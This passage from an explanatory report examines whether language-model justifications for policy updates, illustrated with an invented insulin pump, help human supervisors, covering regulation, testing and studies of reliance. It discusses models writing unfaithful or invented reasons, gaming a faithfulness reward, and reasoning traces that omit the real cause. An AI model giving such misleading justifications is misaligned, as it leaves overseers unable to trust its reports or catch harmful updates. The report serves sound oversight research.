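The driving results suggest some caution about prediction as a training goal. Rewarding the driving model for reasoning that predicted the answer made it slightly less consistent, although that reward did not require explicit forecasts of an action's effects.

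The second reward would compare the reasons in the justification with what influenced the update. With an open model, the program could adapt the formula from Doi and colleagues and calculate how much each past score contributed to the proposed parameters, θ:

influence of a score = log P(θ | full history) − log P(θ | history without that score)

This requires only one extra pass through the model for each score, not dozens of sampled replies. A justification would lose reward if it cited scores with almost no influence or left out the most influential ones. Removing one score at a time could miss a trend that many scores support, so the program should also remove or reverse groups of scores.

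The training histories would have to include both cases where a trend causes the update and cases where the model would have proposed the same parameters without it. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by citing a trend every time. The program would also need to remeasure the influences as training changes the model.

The program cannot remove remembered solutions from the history, so these require a different approach. Researchers could first train the model to favour particular weights for an invented machine, much as Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o invented preferences about condos. They would then know when an update probably came from memory, and could reward justifications that mentioned it.

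Finally, the researchers should keep one test out of training. Activation patching would be a good choice because it does not depend on the wording that the rewards encourage.

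## Why are explanations said to matter where safety is at stake?

Whether justifications are essential to safety, as Zhou and colleagues claim, depends on what people would use them for. An invented insulin pump makes the different uses easier to see. Every few minutes, its controller reads the patient's blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and sets how much insulin to deliver, in units per hour:

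rate = 1.0 + 0.02 × (glucose − 110) + w × (rise in glucose per minute)

Once a week, an optimiser model reads the results so far and may change w. This week it raises w from 0.5 to 0.8 and explains that glucose stayed high after meals. When glucose is 160 and rising by 2 per minute, the old controller delivers 3.0 units per hour and the new one 3.6. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, so someone ought to check the change.

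### Four uses for a reason

**Approving the update.** As with the cart, the person deciding whether to approve the new w mainly needs to know what the machine will now do, so a correct account is enough. The formula shows that the dose rises by 20% in the situation above, and simulated patients can show whether glucose then falls too far. A faithful account would help if the reason for the update were bad. For example, an approver who learned that the optimiser model had interpreted the results backwards could refuse the update without running a simulation.

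**Finding faults.** Suppose the glucose sensor read 40 too high for two days, and those readings led the optimiser model to raise w. An engineer investigating later episodes of low glucose would find the cause fastest if a faithful justification cited those two days. The justification "Glucose stayed high after meals" might be correct for the rest of the week and still lead the engineer to look in the wrong place. The engineer could find the fault without a justification by leaving out one day at a time and rerunning the update, but would first need a reason to suspect the optimiser model.

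To assign responsibility after an accident, investigators mainly need a record of which w was running, who approved it and what that person had read. Even an unfaithful justification belongs in the record, because it is evidence of what the approver was told. If the hospital and the model's supplier dispute why the model proposed 0.8, the stored justification won't settle the dispute. Investigators would have to run the same prompt many times through the same version of the model, which they can't do if nobody kept the prompt or the supplier has withdrawn the model.

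Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. An explanation can likewise help a patient contest a policy update. A patient who had flu last week could object that the week's readings weren't typical, but only if the patient knows that those readings led to the update. The explanation must be faithful, at least in outline, or the patient may argue against a reason that played no part. This use matters less for a crane's controller, which makes no decisions about particular people.

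### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include many AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems used for certain purposes in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. The articles most relevant to justifications are *Article 13*, on transparency, and *Article 14*, on human oversight. The Act calls whoever puts a system on the market the *provider*, and whoever uses it, such as a hospital, the *deployer*.

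| Provision | Requirement | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Deployers can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately | Understanding, by unspecified means |
| 13(3)(b) | Instructions give the tested level of accuracy and, where applicable, describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | Test results and, in some cases, reasons |
| 13(3)(c) | Instructions list any changes that the provider fixed in advance | Limits |
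| 13(3)(f) | Instructions describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | Records |
| 14(4) | Staff can monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state | Control |

Neither article requires a reason for each change. Both concern the system's output, which for the pump is a rate of insulin delivery. The provider could explain that rate with the one-line formula without mentioning the optimiser model. A justification for raising w would be relevant to Article 13 mainly if the proposed update counted as an output. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, lists explainability techniques as a way to help satisfy parts of Article 13, but that doesn't make them compulsory.

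Article 13 also requires the instructions to contain correct information, but it does not similarly require a system's explanations to be faithful. Under Article 14, providers must enable staff to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A convincing justification for every update could increase that tendency.

The Act comes closest to requiring reasons in Article 86, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That right applies to the uses listed in Annex III, not to products such as pumps. It also excludes critical infrastructure, where many controllers operate. The general public has only a limited right to information, for example through a public database of high-risk systems, according to *Transparency towards Stakeholders* in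 *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*.

### When the approved system changes

A provider must put a high-risk system through a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the requirements, and a *substantial modification* requires a new one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft gave the project support or input.

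Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the changes a system undergoes as it continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. CERRE adds that learning must stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

The pump's provider might declare that w will stay between 0.4 and 0.9, and that every update must pass a set of simulations before it reaches a patient. An increase to 0.8 would then be within the plan if it passed the simulations, and an increase to 1.2 would be outside it, whatever reasons the optimiser model gave for either.

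CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. It is unclear how broad they could make it. A provider could declare that each of ten parameters will stay between −6 and 6, as in Prompted Policy Search, but could hardly show that every combination in that range is safe.

An update to one system can also make others less reliable. In an example from CERRE, a hospital program estimates each patient's surgical risk, and other programs use the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The risk program's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the same score now means something different, so the ward alarms may become less reliable although nobody changed them. Even a faithful justification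 for the recalibration might not mention the alarms.

Replacing the optimiser model is a harder case. CERRE asks whether swapping the language model under a hiring tool counts as a substantial modification if it significantly changes the tool's accuracy. In the pump, the swap would leave w as it was and change only later updates to it, so an assessor would need some way to compare the two optimiser models. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses measuring how much a modified general-purpose model's behaviour has changed, either directly from its answers and capabilities or from proxies such as facts about the modification. Neither method requires an explanation from the model.

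### When the EU rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery, including industrial robots, to a group of products that the Act mostly does not govern directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements that reflect those in the Act to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

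The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component". According to the Omnibus's recitals, a system intended solely for performance optimisation or automation, as a policy updater might seem to be, does not fulfil a safety function. But the amended definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* reproduces, also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, so the pump's provider probably couldn't avoid the requirements by calling the optimiser model a performance tool.

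Technical standards would give providers more concrete guidance, but most do not exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

### Medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable arrangement for medical devices. Under a 2022 law, it can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's final December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI devices recommends including a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

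Under the guidance, the description should include a rationale for each planned modification. But the manufacturer gives these rationales in advance, for kinds of change rather than for individual updates. A rationale such as "Adjusting w improves glucose control as a child grows" would not explain why w went to 0.8 this week rather than 0.7.

Each update must pass tests against acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The guidance also recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Changes to a pump's single adjustable weight might fit that description, but a language model's weekly rewrites of the whole controller would not.

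### Explanations in the cockpit

European aviation guidance puts more weight on explanations than the AI Act does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It separates explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators from those for people who use the system in operation, such as pilots. Pilots should get understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system produces its results, at the right time and in the right detail. Applicants for approval should also ensure that the explanations are valid, which is closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act.

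However, the concept paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval. A pilot may need to know why such a system recommends a different runway, but the model has no updates to justify during operation. A controller that a language model adjusts between flights falls outside the guidance, however good its explanations are. Future aviation rules may add requirements, because the Omnibus obliges the European Union to consider the Act's high-risk requirements when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components in aviation.

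### Is it enough to know that something works?

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that a system's well-tested accuracy should usually count for more than an explanation, because theories about why a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood.

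Heart medicine provides an example of a plausible theory that failed. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. In a large trial in the late 1980s, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. The doctors' reasoning was partly correct, because the drugs did suppress the irregular beats.

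But every aspirin tablet contains the same substance, whereas a pump that updates itself every week soon differs from the pump in the trial. London's argument therefore supports testing each update, or testing the whole range of possible updates in advance.

A manufacturer might reply that its trial tested the entire process, including the optimiser model. Suppose 1,000 patients used self-updating pumps for a year, and none of the 52,000 updates caused serious harm. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent updates cause no serious harm, the rate of serious harm is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 1 in 17,000 updates here. That would be good evidence, though updates to the same patient's pump are not fully independent. It would apply only to that optimiser model with that prompt, and to patients like those in the trial.

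Knowing a mechanism helps most when conditions change. Doctors now know that aspirin stops platelets from clumping, so they can anticipate extra bleeding during surgery without waiting for a trial of each operation. Similarly, an engineer who knew that the weekly updates were based on the patient's own readings could foresee that a sensor failure would disrupt them. An unfaithful justification would give the engineer false confidence in such cases.

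In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are mainly concerned that explanations create false confidence. One of their examples is a heat map highlighting the part of a chest X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia. The highlighted area may contain the cloudy patch a radiologist would look for, but also the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner. The map doesn't show which of these the model used, and the doctor is likely to assume it was the cloudy patch. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current methods can't provide reassurance about individual decisions, and they recommend thorough validation instead. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors examine a system's behaviour across many cases.

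A written justification such as "Glucose stayed high after meals" avoids the ambiguity of a heat map because it states the pattern, so the reader doesn't have to guess. But it is more misleading than a heat map if the pattern had nothing to do with the update, because the map is at least derived from a measurement of the model, while the sentence may not be. The distinction between individual decisions and many cases still applies. A supervisor could learn from 400 justifications that the optimiser model's justifications mention meals every week whatever the readings are, even if no single justification was trustworthy.

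Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models simple enough to follow directly instead of explaining complex ones. A completely faithful explanation of a complex model would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Rudin also disputes that simple models are usually less accurate. For example, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use.

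The pump partly meets Rudin's standard, because anyone can work out the dose from its formula. The optimiser model is still a black box, but it only proposes values of w and never sets a dose. That opacity hardly matters if an engineer examines and tests each new formula before it reaches a patient. But if proposals go straight into the pump, the optimiser model is effectively making a high-stakes decision every week, and a readable formula won't show why w keeps rising. The approach also becomes less useful as policies grow, since nobody can take in hundreds of weights at a glance.

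### The case for explanations

Defenders of explanations often value them for finding faults. According to *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, another part of the engineering guide, interpretability can make a system more robust by helping people find and fix performance problems. Ghassemi and colleagues would probably agree, as long as developers do this work and nobody treats the result as a reason to trust a particular output.

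Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading what models write before they answer, in addition to other safety measures. They argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to use its reasoning trace as working memory, so some of the reasoning that matters must appear in text that people can read. They call this an imperfect and fragile opportunity, because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and new training methods could make traces less informative.

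Their argument could apply to the analysis in *SAS-Prompt*, or to the trace of a reasoning model that works through a long reward history, but not to a justification written after the parameters. It also depends on how hard the task is. Choosing one weight for a pump may be easy enough that a model can do it without writing anything down, in which case even a trace could omit the real reason.

### Tests, proofs, limits and undoing

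*Regression tests* are a standard safeguard when engineers change software. Engineers run the old and new versions on a fixed set of scenarios and look for any where the new version does worse. For the pump, the scenarios might be simulated days with late meals, exercise or a faulty sensor. The results are equally valid whether the justification for the update is true, false or missing.

Such tests can miss rare events. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 simulated days without a dangerous low put the rate below about one in 1,000 days, which could still mean one every three years for each patient. Prompted Policy Search runs each policy for 20 episodes, and 20 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Testing many updates also gives harmful ones more chances to pass. If the tests catch 99% of harmful updates and the optimiser model proposes 100 harmful ones, one will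 get through on average.

A *formal safety certificate* is a mathematical proof that the controller can't leave a safe region. One common kind uses a function B that is positive or zero when the machine is safe and negative when it isn't. The engineer proves that, at every step, the controller guarantees:

B(next state) ≥ 0.9 × B(current state)

If B starts out positive, it can shrink but never becomes negative. For the pump, B might be glucose minus 70. When glucose is 100, B is 30. B must then be at least 27 at the next step, so glucose can't fall below 97 at that step. This B would be too simple, because insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it. The engineer would need a B that includes the insulin still in the body, and a good model of how this patient responds to it. If that model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the patient.

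A proof also covers only the controller it was written for, so each update requires a new proof. The engineer can avoid this by writing a single proof that holds for every w from 0.4 to 0.9. This would fit well with EU and US rules on changes planned in advance, since the proof would cover every update the plan allows.

Limits enforced during operation don't depend on the controller. A small separate program could cap insulin delivery at 3.5 units per hour and stop it when glucose is below 80 and falling. It would reduce the updated controller's request for 3.6 units per hour to 3.5. Article 15 of the AI Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. But a controller can do harm without reaching a limit, for instance by delivering slightly too little insulin all day. A cap that suits a teenager may also be far too high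 for a small child.

Being able to undo an update limits how long a bad one lasts. If the pump stores the old value of w, 0.5, the hospital can restore it in seconds once someone notices a problem. But restoring w does not remove the insulin already delivered, so the patient's glucose may keep falling for hours. Undoing an update works better for machines whose mistakes are slow or reversible, such as a heating system that wastes energy.

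A written justification provides no assurance of this kind, but it is very easy to produce, arrives before the new controller runs, and may mention something that nobody thought to test. If the optimiser model attributes the higher w to meals, the engineer could add more simulated meals to the regression tests. Even an invented reason can suggest a useful test. Because the reason may be invented, an engineer can safely add a test or stop an update on the basis of a justification, but should not accept one in place of a test.

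## Do explanations help the people who supervise?

An engineer can use a justification at little risk by treating it as possibly invented, but people may not read justifications that way. Researchers have tested the effect of explanations by giving people an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation, and counting how often they decide correctly. Asking people whether an explanation helped can't replace this test, because in several of these experiments their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't.

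### More agreement, no better judgement

Early studies often found that explanations raised people's accuracy, but those studies used AI systems that were far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 87%, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have looked helpful.

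Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person, because no program at the time could write a good one.

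Bansal and colleagues found that an AI's advice improved people's accuracy on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), but explanations did not improve it significantly further. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when it also explained its recommendation. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, though, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

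A supervisor protects the machine only by rejecting bad updates, so a justification that makes every update easier to approve weakens that protection.

### Explanations from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional assistant. They varied whether the assistant was right and whether its response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. These are the shares of questions that people answered correctly:

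| The response included | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations also raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when the assistant was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so participants had little knowledge to check a persuasive explanation against. A supervisor looking at ten new weights may be in a similar position.

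In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted, with GPT-4o's help, either whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o is also the main model in Prompted Policy Search, and the researchers prompted it for its prediction before its explanation, just as that system requests parameters before reasons. Explanations didn't improve accuracy, whether their tone was neutral or persuasive. People did follow the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that reliance grew at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones.

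Explanations can improve decisions if developers train a model for that purpose. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues asked 1,277 people whether a person or an AI had written short social media posts. The explanations listed features to look for but gave no verdict. Without an explanation, people were right 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Five kinds of explanation raised accuracy to between 51.2% and 55.2%, including one trained on nearly 19,000 judgements of which explanations people preferred. A sixth kind, trained to lead people to the right answer, raised it to 63.8%. The training reward didn't depend on whether the explanations were faithful, so explanations can be useful without describing how the model reached its own answer.

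The less successful explanations were also one-sided. Even when an AI had written the post, fewer than 40% of these explanations pointed to signs of AI writing. A justification for a policy update is one-sided by design, because the optimiser model writes it to support the update it has just proposed. A supervisor could also ask for the best reason to reject the update, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly when Bansal and colleagues had the AI explain its two most likely answers instead of one.

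### When a reader can check the error

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easily the reader can check it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. The 27 participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% when they saw its explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation.

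The result was very different for law school logic questions. The AI answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while people who also saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%. The group with explanations also corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). Although each group had only 20 people, the difference in accuracy is large. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so at least one is probably a reporting error.

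One possible reason, which the experiments didn't test, is that readers can compare a logic question with its explanation line by line, because both are written in sentences. With a visual puzzle, they have to translate the explanation back into shapes. Policy updates are more like the puzzles, because nobody can compare "reacts sooner to a falling pole" with ten decimals at a glance.

Visible contradictions also help people avoid wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 30.3% of people answered correctly, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. In one contradictory response, Brazil was said to have more than two thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were 213 million people out of 430 million, or about half. But only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't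 planted them, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

Direct access to evidence may be more useful than an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. People could use each verdict or do more research, much as a supervisor can approve an update or request more tests. They could also open the two documents behind each verdict. They rated this evidence the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they had a written explanation.

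An explanation can therefore replace the checking it is meant to support. Kim and colleagues' results fit this, because people caught more wrong answers with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. Evidence also has to be easy to reach, since 189 of their 308 participants never opened a link. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people rely less on wrong advice when prompted to deliberate, although they tend to like such prompts less.

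For a cart-pole update, the reviewer's screen could plot every past score against the weight that changed, and show runs of the old and new policies from the same starting positions. The reviewer would record a provisional decision before reading the justification. If the justification claimed that higher values of the weight have gone with longer episodes, the reviewer could check that against the plot in seconds. In Frozen Lake, the same screen would show that the policy heading steadily for the goal usually fails.

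### Robots and code reviews

Studies of people trying to understand learned policies are smaller and measure other things. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) had 13 graduate students look for the event that made an agent switch between two policies, such as being in a certain lane near another car. Eight used an interactive tool and five used a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour. Groups this small can show how people search for a trigger, but they can't reliably show whether the tool or the summary works better.

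In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned from examples how a robot would behave and explained their own reasoning. Across 363 explanations, participants most often worked out which features of the environment the robot avoided and how it weighed them against each other. If supervisors think this way, an explanation such as "accepts a longer route to stay away from the holes" may help them more than a list of altered parameters. But the explanations in this study came from the participants, not from a model.

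Neither study involved approving a change, and there is no known study in which people judged proposed policy updates. The closest evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. Like someone supervising policy updates, these programmers receive a proposed change, usually with a description, and decide whether to accept it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 such reviews by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

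Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, careful reviewers would also approve more and find less to comment on. The pattern is still a reason to check whether people who supervise an optimiser model catch bad updates as well in the third month as in the first.

### Four hundred justifications

Prompted Policy Search produces 400 updates in one trial. Reading all the justifications at one minute each would take 6 hours 40 minutes. One minute is realistic for reading and deciding, since participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent just over a minute on each question with an explanation. Checking the scores and watching simulated runs might take five minutes per update, or more than 33 hours per trial. Zhou and colleagues ran ten trials on each of 15 tasks, so reading every justification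 from one version of their system would take 1,000 hours at one minute each.

Supervisors face the full reading load only if every update runs on a real machine. When the search runs in a simulator, an engineer can wait until it finishes and examine only the policy that will be used. An insulin pump that updates weekly would take nearly eight years to produce 400 justifications, but a hospital with 1,000 such pumps would have 16 hours 40 minutes of reading every week. Supervisors could shorten the work in at least three ways, each of which would miss different kinds of problems.

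A supervisor can read a random 40 of the 400 justifications in 40 minutes. If one update is harmful, the supervisor has a 90% chance of missing it. If 20 are harmful, the chance of missing all of them is about 12%. Sampling can therefore reveal a habit, such as citing the same trend every time, but is a poor way to stop a particular bad update.

**Automatic checking.** A program can compare every justification with the numbers and flag mismatches, such as "raised the weight" when the weight fell, but this comparison can't verify why the model chose the update. AI agents that write code can produce such mismatches too. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which the most common kind was a description of changes the code didn't contain. A program can also test each new policy in a simulator, but it will miss hazards that the simulator leaves out.

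Using another language model as the reviewer may not fill these gaps. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied changes to the files of written instructions that guide coding agents. The strongest AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised. Unlike those files, a controller can be tested in a simulator, so automatic checks should do better on it, but the result is discouraging for any part of the review that depends on judgement.

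Reading only large changes would have caught the Pong update that reworked every weight to fix one rare failure. But the size of a change in the parameters is a poor measure of its effect. Doubling all ten cart-pole parameters alters no push, because the higher of the two scores stays higher. Yet if the right-hand weight on angular velocity exceeds the left-hand one by 0.1, lowering the right-hand weight by 0.2 reverses the cart's response to that velocity. A better measure is how often the old and new policies push differently when run on the same recorded states. Small changes can also accumulate, so the new policy should be compared with the last one that a person approved, not with the previous update.

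### An experiment with harmful updates

In the missing experiment, control engineers would approve or reject cart-pole updates. Each engineer might judge 40 updates, ten of which make the controller worse. The researchers would know which ten from running thousands of simulated episodes. Every engineer would see the old and new parameters and the reward history. The researchers would randomly assign each engineer to receive no text, faithful justifications, or plausible but false ones.

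Faithful justifications are hard to obtain from a language model, because nobody can be sure what produced its updates. The researchers could instead write a simple program to propose the updates, so that they know the cause of each one. Suppose the program has a fault that makes it read some scores backwards. Higher weights on angular velocity have scored better, but it lowers the weight from 1.4 to 0.2:

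| Group | Text with the update | What the scores would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No text | None | Higher values did better |
| Faithful | "Lowered the weight because lower values have scored better." | The stated reason is wrong |
| Plausible but false | "Lowered the weight so that the cart makes smoother corrections." | Nothing about the stated reason |

Some harmful updates in the experiment should have a different cause, such as a real trend in the scores that came from a few lucky episodes. A faithful justification would then describe the scores correctly and might make the update harder to reject. Without such cases, the experiment would favour faithful justifications because every bad reason would be easy to spot.

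A language model could write the false justifications. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), researchers had GPT-3 explain why true headlines were false and false ones true, then measured how 1,192 people's beliefs changed. False and faithful justifications should have the same length and tone, so that only the reasons differ.

The researchers should report decisions on harmful and good updates separately. Suppose engineers who see no justifications reject six of the ten harmful updates and approve 24 of the 30 good ones. With false justifications, they might reject only four harmful updates but approve 27 good ones. Accuracy would rise from 75% to 77.5%, even though the engineers approved six harmful updates instead of four.

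The experiment would need about 390 decisions on harmful updates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share that people reject. If each engineer reviewed ten harmful updates, that would take 39 engineers per group, and more in practice because some people are consistently stricter than others. A longer version could test whether attention fades by spreading several hundred updates over some weeks and making the harmful ones rare.

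Language models couldn't substitute for the engineers. When Shu and colleagues had a model act as a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, while real people given the same explanations were right 51.3% of the time.

A fourth group should see simulated runs of the old and new policies instead of text. If that group rejected as many harmful updates as the group with faithful justifications, a company would have little reason to rely on justifications, even faithful ones, when approving updates.
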